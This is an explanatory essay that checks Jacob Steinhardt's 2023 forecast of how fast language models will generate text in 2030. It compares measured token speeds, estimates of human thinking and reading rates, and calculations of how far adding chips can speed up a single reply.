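# How fast language models generate text: the 2023 forecast for 2030 and the speeds measured since

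## The 2023 forecast and its units

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one small piece at a time. Their speed depends on the size of the model, the chips that run it and how many people share those chips. That speed affects how long a reader waits, and it also limits how soon a model can finish writing a program or working through a proof, since the model does both by generating text.

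In a June 2023 blog post, *What will GPT-2030 look like*, the UC Berkeley machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt forecast how fast language models would generate text in 2030 (Steinhardt, 2023). He imagined a system, GPT2030, with the skills, computing resources and speed he projected for that year's large language models. GPT-4 had come out three months earlier and surprised many people. He attributed such surprises to a habit of looking at the current state of the art and adding whatever improvements feel reasonable. His alternative was to measure the historical rate of progress and extend it, allowing for anything likely to slow it down or speed it up.

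Speed is one of five properties he tried to project, along with skill at particular tasks such as coding and mathematics, the number of copies an organisation could run at once, the pooling of what those copies learn, and training on data other than text and images. His central estimate was that GPT2030 would process words about 5 times as fast as a person thinks, and that its operators could raise this to 125 times by paying five times as much for each unit of computation. The essay's larger claims depend on these numbers. For instance, he estimated that whoever trained GPT2030 would have enough computing power for 1.8 million years of work at human speed, which copies running at 5 times human speed would complete in 2.4 months.

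### Tokens, forward passes and batches

Language models work on tokens rather than words. A token can be a single character, a fragment of a word or a whole word, and common words are usually a single token. In John D. Cook's *The difference between tokens and words*, "trumpet" is one token while "flugelhorn" is four (fl, ug, el and horn). OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of an English word.

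Steinhardt used the same ratio, expressed as 1.33 tokens per word. He set human thinking at 380 words a minute, based mainly on research on inner speech, and rounded the product to 500 tokens a minute, or 8.3 a second. A model's human multiple is its speed divided by that rate. In a footnote, he said he thought 1.33 was too low and that 1.5 or even 2 might be more realistic. At 2 tokens per word, a person would think at about 760 tokens a minute, and every multiple computed from token counts would shrink by about a third.

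To produce a token, a model runs one forward pass, a computation that goes through all of its layers in order. Steinhardt studied how long this step takes in an earlier essay, *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (2022), counting only elapsed time. If a thousand forward passes run side by side and each takes a second, he counts one second, not one millisecond. Elapsed time matters because each new token depends on the one before it, so the passes for a single reply cannot run side by side. A reply of 1,000 tokens ordinarily needs about 1,000 passes in a row.

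The model can process all the tokens of the user's input together, typically in one step, because they are all available from the start. According to Gschwind in *AI: It's All About Inference Now*, the length of that step determines how long the user waits for the first token of the reply. The system also stores intermediate results for every token it has processed in a KV cache, so each later pass has to compute only the newest token.

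Input processing and generation also load the hardware differently. In both, a chip must fetch the model's parameters (the numbers fixed by training) from memory before it can multiply anything by them. A long prompt gives the chip plenty of arithmetic to do per fetch, while a single new token gives it almost none. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online guide How To Scale Your Model, puts the point where arithmetic takes as long as fetching at about 240 tokens per pass for Google's TPU v5e chip, when each parameter takes two bytes. Most prompts are well above that length, but a reply in progress supplies only one token per pass.

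Operators therefore pool many users' requests into a batch and run one forward pass for all of them. Steinhardt's 2022 essay gives the example of a toy network of 16 matrices, each 4,096 by 4,096, on Nvidia's A100 chip. With one input, fetching the matrices takes 330 microseconds and the multiplications take 1.6, so the arithmetic units do useful work about 0.5% of the time. With 256 inputs, fetching takes 350 microseconds and the multiplications take 400, so the chip does 256 times the work in about a fifth more time.

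Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, puts the same point in a formula for the simplest case, a model on one chip with short inputs:

$$\text{time per token} = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *p* the bytes each one occupies, *B* the memory bandwidth (bytes fetched per second), *C* the arithmetic operations the chip can do per second, and *b* the number of requests in the batch. The left-hand term is the fetching time, which does not depend on *b*. Extra requests therefore add no time until the right-hand term, the arithmetic time, equals the fetching time. This happens at *b* = *pC*/2*B*, or roughly 200 requests on the A100 figures in Steinhardt's example. Beyond that point, each user's tokens are generated more slowly and the cost per token stops falling.

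Real systems reach the trade-off sooner, because the chip also has to read a separate cache for each request. How To Scale Your Model calculates the theoretical limits for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with its cache shrunk to a fifth of the usual size, on eight TPU v5e chips. With one user, the limit is 240 tokens a second. With 64 users, the total rises to about 3,760 tokens a second, but each user receives only 59.

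Generation speed, the subject of Steinhardt's forecast, is the rate at which one user's reply arrives, 240 and then 59 tokens a second in the example. Throughput is the total for all users, 240 and then 3,760, and it largely determines what a token costs. Reports about fast inference (the running of a trained model) often give only throughput. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes machines with eight Nvidia H100 chips, each machine taking in 52,300 input tokens and producing 22,300 output tokens a second. The output figure is about 2,700 times the human thinking rate, but it does not show how long any one person waited. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*, with test runs from 2026, reports both a throughput of 1,779 tokens a second per chip and a generation speed of 50 tokens a second per user.

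### What Steinhardt measured in April 2023

He started from a small experiment that Lev McKinney ran for him. McKinney asked each model to count from 1 to *n*, for nineteen values of *n* from 100 to 1,900. Since a number can take more than one token, he stopped each run once the model had produced *n* tokens and recorded the time elapsed. He then fitted a straight line to the times against the lengths. The line's intercept accounts for the fixed delay in every request, however short the reply, and its slope is the time per additional token. For GPT-4 the slope was about 0.12 seconds.

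McKinney accessed OpenAI's two models over the internet, as a paying developer would. He used a single A100 to run Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes from the research group EleutherAI.

| Model | Tokens per minute | Tokens per second | Human multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 493 | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,641 | 27 | 3.3 |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 1,801 | 30 | 3.6 |
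| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 2,659 | 44 | 5.3 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 4,568 | 76 | 9.1 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 7,040 | 117 | 14 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 11,039 | 184 | 22 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 21,580 | 360 | 43 |
| Pythia, 70 million | 31,809 | 530 | 64 |

The best model at the time generated text at almost exactly the assumed speed of human thought, and OpenAI's cheaper model was about three times as fast. Small models were already well above the central range of the forecast for 2030. A speed forecast therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of model. Steinhardt's is about the large models of 2030, not whichever system generates text fastest.

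Across the Pythia family, speed was roughly inversely proportional to size to the power 0.6. Doubling the parameters reduced speed by about a third, and multiplying them by ten reduced it by three-quarters. Erdil's formula would give a steeper fall, because a model twice the size would run at half the speed if fetching parameters took all the time. Overhead probably explains the gap. At the A100's published bandwidth, fetching 70 million two-byte parameters takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, which would allow more than 10,000 tokens a second, but McKinney measured 530. The 12-billion-parameter model came much closer to its limit, generating 30 tokens a second out of a possible 65 to 85, depending on which version of the A100 he used. Between the two largest models the exponent is already nearer 0.7, so using 0.6 for much bigger models would probably overestimate their speed.

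Steinhardt knew these speeds could be improved. Nvidia had reported about 80 tokens a second for a model comparable to the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, nearly double what McKinney got from ordinary tools. Commercial models were also getting faster. In the week before the essay appeared, a tracker kept by Fabien Roger showed GPT-4 at about 12 tokens a second, up by almost half since April. Steinhardt took this as a sign of both room and desire for improvement, which is a fair reading, though an outsider cannot tell whether such an increase comes from better software, newer chips or fewer users in each batch.

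### The forecast

Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030 is 5 times human speed in words per minute, with a range of 0.5 to 20 times. The range runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so he gave a 25% chance to speeds below it and a 25% chance to speeds above it. A result of 0.4 or 30 times human speed would therefore not refute the forecast. He said the range was probably too narrow, because he had modelled only the main line of development and left out other kinds of surprises.

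In tokens, the forecast comes out as follows.

| Human multiple | Place in the forecast | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25th percentile | 190 | 4 | 240 ms |
| 1 | Human thinking rate | 380 | 8.3 | 120 ms |
| 5 | Median | 1,900 | 42 | 24 ms |
| 20 | 75th percentile | 7,600 | 167 | 6 ms |
| 125 | Option, at lower throughput | 47,500 | about 1,040 | just under 1 ms |

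The median is a modest speed for the hardware available when he wrote. An H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, can read its entire 80-gigabyte memory in about 24 milliseconds, according to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, the web summary of Erdil's paper. One full read per token gives 42 tokens a second.

Steinhardt chose 5 times human speed more because of demand than engineering. He thought that around that point, further increases would start to bring diminishing practical benefits, so developers would have less reason to pursue them. This is an odd basis for an essay that set out to extend measured trends, but he had only one round of measurements and two months of changes in GPT-4's speed to work from. After more than ten hours with data on model sizes and chip designs, he wrote, "I mostly concluded that I am very uncertain" about how the competing pressures would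 play out.

Larger models take longer to run, especially if they have more layers. Engineers can split a wide layer across many chips that work at the same time, but the layers have to run one after another, however many chips they use.

Against this, he expected a good deal of optimisation. Developers could let a model stop early on easy tokens, have it attend to only part of the preceding text, spread each pass over more chips, or buy better chips. He saw considerable room for gains in the last two. Memory bandwidth had risen from 720 gigabytes a second on Nvidia's P100 in 2016 to about 3,070 on the H100 in 2022. But the chips' arithmetic speed had grown more than their bandwidth, so each newer chip needed a bigger share of the work to stay busy, which reduces the gain from splitting a model across many chips. He also expected commercial pressure to make models comfortable to use, which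 to him meant generating text faster than a person reads.

The last of these considerations has held up least well. Epoch AI recalls that a few years ago 10 tokens a second, roughly human reading speed, counted as good enough, and calls that benchmark obsolete now that models reason at length before they answer and run inside automated loops. When no human reads most of the text, reading speed is no longer a natural place for generation speed to level off. If Steinhardt's median rests on diminishing benefits, and those benefits now diminish at much higher speeds than he supposed, there is reason to expect a figure above 5, though this doesn't prove that anyone can supply such speeds cheaply.

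The figure of 125 times human speed comes from the median forecast of 5, which assumes that operators run their chips for maximum throughput. Steinhardt argued that they could instead spread each pass over many more chips, which would cut throughput by some factor and raise speed by the square of that factor. A fivefold cut in throughput would make each reply 25 times faster, and 25 times the median of 5 is 125. The figure therefore describes a choice open to operators if the median holds, and has no percentile of its own. The same fivefold cut would yield 12.5 times human speed from a model at the bottom of his range and 500 times from one at the top.

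His illustration of this option seems to contain a slip. He wrote that the organisation could run a fifth as many copies at 125 times human speed, so that 360,000 agents would each do a year's work in three days. But under his rule, one copy running 25 times faster replaces 125 ordinary ones, so the 1.8 million copies would become 14,400, which is 25 times fewer than 360,000. Each would still finish a year's work in about three days, but 360,000 years of work would take 2.4 months on the same chips.

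Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to fail at some tasks that people find easy and to master others that they find hard, so he proposed calling a model running at 5 or 125 times human speed a "sped-up worker" rather than a sped-up human. At 125 times human speed, it would finish a day's mental work in minutes, provided it could do the work. He also doubted that it could work for long unattended. His very rough guess was that GPT2030 would do the equivalent of several days of human work before someone had to reset or redirect it. At 5 times human speed, a person would have to check in every several hours.

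## How fast people think, in words per minute

Every multiple in Steinhardt's forecast is relative to a human thinking rate of 380 words a minute. In an appendix, he considered five candidates for that rate. Three were the rates of speaking (160 words a minute), reading (300) and listening (about 400). The other two were estimates for inner speech, the silent talking that many people experience when they think. He got 380 words a minute by counting the clipped phrases people report, which he called elliptic thought, and about 4,200 by counting the same thoughts expanded into full sentences. He chose 380 because most of the five rates fell between 300 and 400.

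Using 4,200 words per minute as the speed of human thought would lower his median forecast for 2030 from 5 times human speed to a little under half of it.

### Korba's study of inner speech

Both inner-speech rates come from an experiment by Rodney Korba of the College of Wooster. Steinhardt dates it to 2016, but Korba published it in 1990 in *The Rate of Inner Speech*, a paper in the journal Perceptual and Motor Skills. Korba gave people verbal problems to solve silently and recorded the electrical activity of their speech muscles. They reported the words that had gone through their minds during each problem (the elliptical count), then expanded those words into a full statement of how they had solved it (the extended count). The extended count was equivalent to speech at more than 4,000 words a minute.

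Suppose someone solves a word puzzle in three seconds. At 380 words a minute, about 19 words pass through their mind in that time. The rate of 4,200 instead counts the 210 words of an explanation they composed afterwards. Some of those words may describe steps that were never in words, or justify an answer that simply came to mind. The extended rate therefore measures the length of an explanation relative to the time taken to find the answer, so a more talkative person would seem to think faster.

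The elliptic rate comes closer to measuring something that happened during the task. Korba compared the elliptic counts with the muscle recordings to see whether people's reports matched any physical activity. Even so, the counts depend on people accurately remembering a few seconds of thought. How closely the two counts were related also depended on how simple the task was and how fast people worked, so the elevenfold gap between them may not hold for long or difficult thinking.

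Researchers who timed inner speech more directly found its speed much closer to that of ordinary talking. Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016), in *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, asked 20 adults to produce the first sentence that came to mind, sometimes silently and sometimes aloud, and to time themselves. The silent sentences were faster by a small but statistically significant amount. Brock (2008), in *The Rate of Inner Speech*, a master's thesis that Netsell supervised, found no significant difference in the averages. Some participants were faster silently and others aloud. Among older studies, Dell (1992) cites one that found similar rates and several that found inner speech faster.

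If people say full sentences in their heads at roughly the speed they say them aloud, the rate is nearer 160 than 380 words a minute. Korba's 380 can still be right if people skip or barely pronounce many words in inner speech, but it would then be a poor comparison for a model that writes complete sentences.

### Reading, listening and speaking

Steinhardt's other reason for choosing 380 was that reading and listening rates lay close to it. Both now look too high.

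The forecast's reading rate of 300 words a minute came from a 2009 review by Rayner and Clifton, who gave 250 to 350 for skilled readers. Brysbaert, in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies, with 18,573 participants in total, and found averages of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction and 260 for fiction. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300. He traced the familiar figure of 300 to tests that favoured fast reading. In 1901, for example, Edmund Huey timed 20 university students on pages from an interesting novel, and Miles Tinker later used passages written for primary-school children. Successive reviews then repeated a 1978 table of ten skilled readers, who averaged 308.

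For listening, Steinhardt relied on experiments with sped-up speech, which suggested that people could follow it at two or three times the normal rate. *A Lingering Question Addressed* (Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues, 2021) tested listening and reading in the same people with matched texts. Listening comprehension held up at 270 words a minute but fell steeply at 315. When the same people read at their own pace, they averaged 269 words a minute. The researchers concluded that the same time constraints apply to reading and listening.

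The speaking rate is better supported. Brysbaert gives 140 to 180 words a minute for audiobooks and an average of 183 across 77 studies of reading aloud.

With these corrections, speaking stays near 160 words a minute, while reading falls to about 240 or 260 and listening to about 270. The estimates Steinhardt saw clustering between 300 and 400 now cluster around 250, and only Korba's experiment supports the forecast's figure of 380. A thinking rate of 250 words a minute would raise every multiple of human speed in the forecast by about half. GPT-4, which the forecast put at almost exactly human speed in April 2023, would have been about 1.5 times as fast as a person.

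### How much thought is in words

All these rates describe language, and people do not always think in language. To find out how often they do, psychologists have given people beepers that go off at random during the day and asked what was in their minds just before the beep. *Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) reviews this work. In one of the first studies, college students filled in a short questionnaire after each beep and reported an interior monologue in roughly three-quarters of the samples. Later studies used Descriptive Experience Sampling, in which researchers train people to describe the moment before the beep and then interview them about it in detail. Those studies found inner speech in only 20% to 25% of samples.

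Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey argue in *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking* (2013) that the lower figure is more accurate because their method discourages people from generalising about how they usually think. Critics reply that such intensive interviews may shape what people report. Either way, much of what people describe is something other than inner speech, such as mental images or what Hurlburt and his co-authors call unsymbolized thinking, a definite thought with no words or images.

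Nedergaard and Lupyan cite evidence that inner speech ranges from nearly constant in some adults to non-existent in others, although at least one critic disputes that anyone lacks it entirely. Nedergaard and Lupyan compared 46 people who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those who reported little did worse on a verbal memory test and had more difficulty judging rhymes.

Researchers have also tested what happens when they block people's inner speech by having them repeat a word or a string of numbers during another task. According to Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, this makes it harder to remember lists and to switch between tasks, but it generally disrupts logical reasoning no more than tapping out a spatial pattern does. They conclude that inner speech does not seem necessary for such reasoning, even when the problem is verbal. If people can reason about as well with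 their inner speech blocked, its rate in words per minute is at best a rough measure of how fast they reason.

It is also unclear how condensed inner speech usually is. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that speech becomes abbreviated as children internalise it, until a single word such as "interview" can stand for the worries, hopes and preparations that go with it. Fernyhough's theory treats this condensed form as the default and holds that people use full sentences under stress or difficulty. But only 36% of responses to one questionnaire indicated condensed inner speech, and Hurlburt and his co-authors found that people generally spoke to themselves in complete sentences. If they are right, Korba's elliptic rate describes a less common kind of inner speech.

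### Human thought in bits per second

Some researchers measure the speed of thought in bits instead of words. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. In one of their examples, the game of Twenty Questions, a player chooses an item within a few seconds, and twenty yes-or-no answers can identify it from among about a million. That is about 20 bits in a few seconds, or 10 bits a second or less.

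Typing gives a more exact calculation. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or two words a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, a figure that goes back to Claude Shannon's work in 1951. With five characters to a word, the rate is

$$2\ \tfrac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \tfrac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \tfrac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \tfrac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

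To check whether slow fingers were the cause, Zheng and Meister looked at competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A recent record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. Contestants who memorise strings of binary digits manage about 5 bits a second, and the fastest memoriser of a shuffled deck of cards about 18.

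Estimates based on language can be higher. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found that speakers of 17 languages convey about 39 bits a second on average. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, the researchers multiplied the information in each syllable, between 5 and 8 bits depending on the language, by the number of syllables spoken per second. Zheng and Meister include the 39 in their table, but their own calculation for English speech at 160 words a minute gives 13. The threefold gap is probably mostly because the methods use different amounts of surrounding text to predict what comes next. Estimates of this kind are therefore accurate to within a factor of a few.

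That is precise enough to cast doubt on the extended rate of inner speech. At five bits a word, 380 words a minute is 32 bits a second, which is high but within the range Zheng and Meister report. At the same five bits a word, 4,200 words a minute is 350 bits a second, about seven times the highest figure in their table. Most of the words in Korba's extended statements must therefore have been predictable from the clipped version, or people added them later.

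Other scientists have mostly accepted the estimate for deliberate tasks and argued about what it leaves out. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, described the limit to Scientific American as "roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation." Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025). Paradromics, which has a commercial interest in the question because it develops brain implants, objects that a test in which people tell cats from dogs records only one bit per picture, however much else they see.

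Zheng and Meister answer that much of this apparent richness is an illusion, because people see sharp detail only near the centre of their gaze. Sauerbrei's point about walking also has little bearing on language models, since the relevant comparison is with deliberate mental work. A more important limitation here is that bits measure the result a person selects, regardless of the effort behind it. A chess player who spends a minute choosing among 32 possible moves produces 5 bits, or less than a tenth of a bit a second, even if they think very hard.

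Converting to bits also doesn't help much in comparing people with models, because the human figure of 10 bits a second is the typist's 120 words a minute in different units. By the typing formula, a model that writes 4,500 words a minute produces 375 bits a second, about 38 times the human figure. Dividing 4,500 by 120 gives the same answer.

### One model speed against each human rate

A model that generates 100 tokens a second writes about 4,500 words a minute at 1.33 tokens a word. At the ratios Steinhardt thought more realistic, it writes 4,000 (1.5 tokens a word) or 3,000 (2 tokens a word). The table divides each of these speeds by the human rates. The 40 words a minute for ordinary typing is an assumed round number.

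| Human activity | Words per minute | Multiple at 1.33 tokens a word | At 1.5 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended inner speech (Steinhardt's figure, from Korba) | 4,200 | 1.1 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| Listening (Steinhardt) | 400 | 11 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Elliptic inner speech (Steinhardt's figure, from Korba) | 380 | 12 | 11 | 8 |
| Reading (Steinhardt) | 300 | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| Listening (Kuperman and colleagues) | 270 | 17 | 15 | 11 |
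| Reading non-fiction (Brysbaert) | 238 | 19 | 17 | 13 |
| Speaking (Steinhardt) | 160 | 28 | 25 | 19 |
| Typing, advanced (Zheng and Meister) | 120 | 38 | 33 | 25 |
| Typing, ordinary (assumed) | 40 | 113 | 100 | 75 |

The same model is about as fast as a person or more than 100 times as fast, depending on which row is used for human thinking speed. The tokens-per-word ratio affects the comparison much less.

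Someone reading a reply as it appears, at 238 words a minute, gets through about 5 tokens a second, so a model generating 100 tokens a second finishes long before they do. The old rule of thumb that people read 10 tokens a second implies 450 words a minute, well above what most adults manage. For a voice assistant, the limit is how fast people can listen. Many couldn't follow speech faster than about 270 words a minute, or 6 tokens a second, though a faster model could still start talking sooner.

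Typing speed is a suitable benchmark for how quickly a model could do the work of someone at a keyboard. It probably understates the model's advantage in original writing, because it excludes the time a writer spends deciding what to say. Steinhardt similarly pointed out that people produce code and arguments with references much more slowly than ordinary prose. He also noted that models are wordy, so each of their words may convey less than a person's.

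Comparing a model with a person working through a problem is harder, because the answer depends on how much the model has to write. If it could reason in clipped phrases, as people seem to, the multiple of 12 would be reasonable. If it has to spell out every step, Korba's extended rate is relevant, even though it is a weak measure of human thought. In the three-second puzzle, a model that needed all 210 words of the explanation would take 2.8 seconds to generate about 280 tokens, hardly faster than the person.

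A rate of 380 words a minute is better treated as a convention than as a measured speed of thought. Steinhardt stated his forecast in words, so the tokens-per-word ratio affects only the token speed a model needs to meet it. His median forecast of 1,900 words a minute equals 42 tokens a second at 1.33 tokens a word, 48 at 1.5 and 63 at 2.

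## How far one reply can be sped up by adding chips

Steinhardt's figure of 125 times human speed depends on a rule he worked out in 2022. Under this rule, an operator who spreads a model over more chips can make each reply *k*² times faster and lose only a factor of *k* in throughput. In the forecast, he expected this to work for speed-ups of at least 100-fold. The rule accounts for the time chips take to fetch a model's parameters and multiply by them. It leaves out the fixed delay each time chips exchange results, which matters a great deal on GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip that runs most language models).

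### The memory limit

For a single user, the time a chip takes to fetch the model's parameters, also called its weights, sets the shortest possible time per token. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, occupies 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An H100 reads about 3,300 gigabytes a second, so

$$\frac{140\ \text{GB}}{3{,}300\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 42\ \text{ms per token}$$

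or 24 tokens a second. Faster arithmetic would not help. The example is slightly artificial, because an H100 holds only 80 gigabytes, but two of them can store half the weights each and read their halves at the same time. That doubles the limit to 47 tokens a second. Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two doubles it again.

Batching lowers the cost of each token but can't make a reply faster than this limit. In *How fast can an LLM go?*, a blog post revised in July 2026, Finn calculates that if 64 users share the two-chip, one-byte version, each gets 78 tokens a second, compared with 97 for a user alone, and each token costs about a fiftieth as much. Finn also compared such limits with benchmark results and found that most real systems achieved 20% to 50% of the theoretical limit.

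To speed up a single reply, an operator has to shrink the weights, buy faster memory, get more than one token out of each pass (as speculative decoding does) or divide the weights among more chips. If dividing them worked perfectly, 100 H100s would read Llama 3 70B's two-byte weights in 0.42 milliseconds and generate almost 2,400 tokens a second.

### Where the rule comes from

A forward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications, each of which needs the result of the one before. Large models in 2022 required 100 to 200 of them in a row. Steinhardt asked how quickly a group of chips could complete one multiplication.

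Take a matrix with *d* rows and *d* columns. Cut it into square blocks with sides of length *m* and put each block on its own chip, which requires (*d*/*m*)² chips. For a batch of *b* requests, each chip receives part of the input, multiplies it by its block and passes on the result. At two bytes per number, it has to move 2*m*² bytes for the block and 4*mb* bytes for the inputs and outputs, and it has to perform 2*m*²*b* arithmetic operations. With *B* for memory bandwidth and *C* for arithmetic speed, as before, the multiplication takes

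$$t = \max\left(\frac{2m^2 + 4mb}{B},\ \frac{2m^2b}{C}\right)$$

Steinhardt's full version adds a term for data sent over the network, which shrinks with *m* and *b* just as the memory term does.

The formula does not include the width of the matrix, *d*, so a wider model needs more chips but no more time. Smaller blocks are faster, but below a certain size each chip spends longer moving data than multiplying, and part of its arithmetic capacity goes unused. For an A100, the smallest block and batch sizes that keep the chip fully busy are both about 470, if the network is fast enough. At that size, one matrix multiplication takes about 0.7 microseconds in theory.

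Now suppose the operator makes both the side of the block and the batch *k* times smaller.

1. The arithmetic on each chip falls by a factor of *k*³, because *m*²*b* multiplies three quantities that have each shrunk by *k*.
2. The data each chip moves falls by only *k*², because *m*² and *mb* each multiply two such quantities.
3. Moving data is now the slower job, so the time per multiplication falls by *k*².
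4. The matrix covers *k*² times as many chips. This larger group makes *k*² times as many passes a second, but each pass serves *k* times fewer requests. The group's output is therefore *k* times higher on *k*² times the chips, and output per chip falls by a factor of *k*.

With *k* = 5, the operator merges 25 groups of chips into one. Before the merger, each group serves 470 requests at, say, 5 times human speed, for a total of 11,750 requests. Afterwards, the merged group serves 94 requests at 125 times human speed. There is one fast copy for every 125 slow ones, and each runs 25 times as fast, so the same chips produce a fifth as much text.

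In the appendix to his forecast, Steinhardt used a block size of 1,024 for the A100. At that size, the largest matrices in GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, would be split across 576 chips, or 72 machines with eight chips each. He estimated that this alone would make GPT-3 at least 30 times faster than on one machine, with only a slight loss of throughput. Applying *k* = 5 on top of that would use 14,400 chips for a single multiplication.

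Steinhardt expected the method to help less on newer chips, since they need larger blocks to run at full efficiency. By his measure, the speed available at full efficiency falls 12-fold from the later version of the A100 to the H100. That overstates the decline, because he used the H100's speed for one-byte numbers, 2,000 trillion operations a second, but the A100's speed for two-byte numbers. With the H100's two-byte speed of about 1,000 trillion, the decline is threefold.

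### The delay he set aside

Steinhardt also estimated how fast a real cluster of A100s could be. With a high-end network, the formula gave about 1.2 microseconds per multiplication. In practice, chips reach only 30% to 50% of their rated speed, and memory and network delays add about 1.5 microseconds, so he raised his estimate to 4 to 5 microseconds per multiplication. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, needs 160 multiplications in a row, so a forward pass would take about 0.7 milliseconds. That is around 1,400 tokens a second, or 170 times the human thinking rate, without sacrificing throughput. A few months later, GPT-4 was generating 8 tokens a second for paying users.

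This estimate includes a synchronisation delay, but the *k*² rule leaves it out, although Steinhardt noted that delays of a few microseconds per layer would eventually limit the speed-up. By his figures, roughly 3 of the 4.5 microseconds per multiplication are work that can be divided among more chips, and the other 1.5 are the delay. With *k* = 5, the work shrinks to 0.12 microseconds but the delay stays the same, so the multiplication becomes less than 3 times faster instead of 25 times. Output per chip falls about 45-fold instead of fivefold, because 25 times as many chips spend most of their time waiting.

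A model that starts out slower can be sped up by a larger factor. At the median forecast of 5 times human speed, a token takes 24 milliseconds, of which 160 delays of 1.5 microseconds make up only 0.24 milliseconds. Dividing the rest by 25 and adding the delays back gives about 1.2 milliseconds per token, or 100 times human speed. If the delay stayed at 1.5 microseconds however many chips shared the model, the claim of 125 times would be only about a quarter too high. But the delay grows as chips are added, which is a more serious problem for the claim.

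### Erdil's equation

Erdil argues that synchronisation delay keeps companies from serving their models at much higher speeds, even if halving the efficiency of the hardware makes a model four times faster. When a matrix is split into blocks across chips, each chip holds only part of every sum, and the chips have to add their parts together before the next multiplication can start. This exchange takes time even when they have almost no data to send. On a machine with eight H100s, one of Nvidia's standard methods takes 30 microseconds to combine a single byte, according to Erdil's summary for Epoch AI.

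His simplest model arranges the chips that share a sum in a ring, where each one passes data to its neighbour. A ring of *R* chips needs *R* − 1 hops to add up the parts and another *R* − 1 to hand round the total. If *G* chips share a matrix that has been cut evenly in both directions, each ring contains √*G* of them. The time per token is then

$$\text{time per token} = 2Lrh\left(\sqrt{G}-1\right) + \frac{pN}{GB}$$

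Here *L* is the number of layers, *r* the number of exchanges per layer and *h* the time per hop. The weights again occupy *pN* bytes. Erdil chooses the batch so that arithmetic takes exactly as long as reading the weights and overlaps with it, which is why arithmetic has no term of its own. An ordinary layer has four multiplications in a row, and each one ends in an exchange. (Google's PaLM models run two parts of each layer side by side, which can cut the four to two.)

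Adding chips shortens the reading time but lengthens the exchanges. Reading time can only fall towards zero, while exchange time keeps growing, so at some number of chips the total must reach a minimum. Setting the derivative with respect to *G* to zero gives

$$G^* = \left(\frac{pN}{LrhB}\right)^{2/3}$$

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers. With four exchanges per layer and one microsecond per hop, *Lrh* is 0.32 milliseconds. A single H100 would need 42.4 milliseconds to read the two-byte weights, which is 133 times as long. The optimum number of chips is 133 to the power of two-thirds, or 26. The table shows the equation's results for smaller and larger numbers of chips.

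| H100s | Exchanging results (ms) | Reading weights (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 10.6 | 89 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 154 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 219 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 235 |
| 64 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 194 |
| 256 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 102 |

Speed peaks at 26 chips, at 235 tokens a second, or 28 times the human thinking rate. The last ten of those chips add only 7%, and with 256 chips the model is slower than with 8. Under Steinhardt's rule, going from 4 chips to 100, the 25-fold increase that *k* = 5 requires, should make replies 25 times faster. By Erdil's equation, they would be only 1.8 times faster, at 162 tokens a second.

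He calculated the maximum for other models on the same assumptions, using an outside account of GPT-4's design.

| Model | Best number of H100s | Maximum tokens per second | Human multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 966 | 116 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 234 | 28 |
| GPT-3 | 42 | 148 | 18 |
| PaLM-540B | 79 | 86 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 173 | 56 | 7 |

Even the 8-billion-parameter model falls short of 1,040 tokens a second, which is 125 times human speed. GPT-4's maximum speed is barely above Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030.

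### What Erdil's model implies about size and bandwidth

When the best number of chips is large, the shortest time per token is approximately

$$3\,(Lrh)^{2/3}\left(\frac{pN}{B}\right)^{1/3}$$

Reply speed grows only as the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling bandwidth makes a reply 26% faster, while halving the time per hop makes it 59% faster. Adding layers slows a reply more than widening them does, because each extra layer adds both weights and exchanges. In well-proportioned models, the number of layers grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters. Under the formula, time per token is then proportional to the square root of model size, so a model four times as large runs at half the speed.

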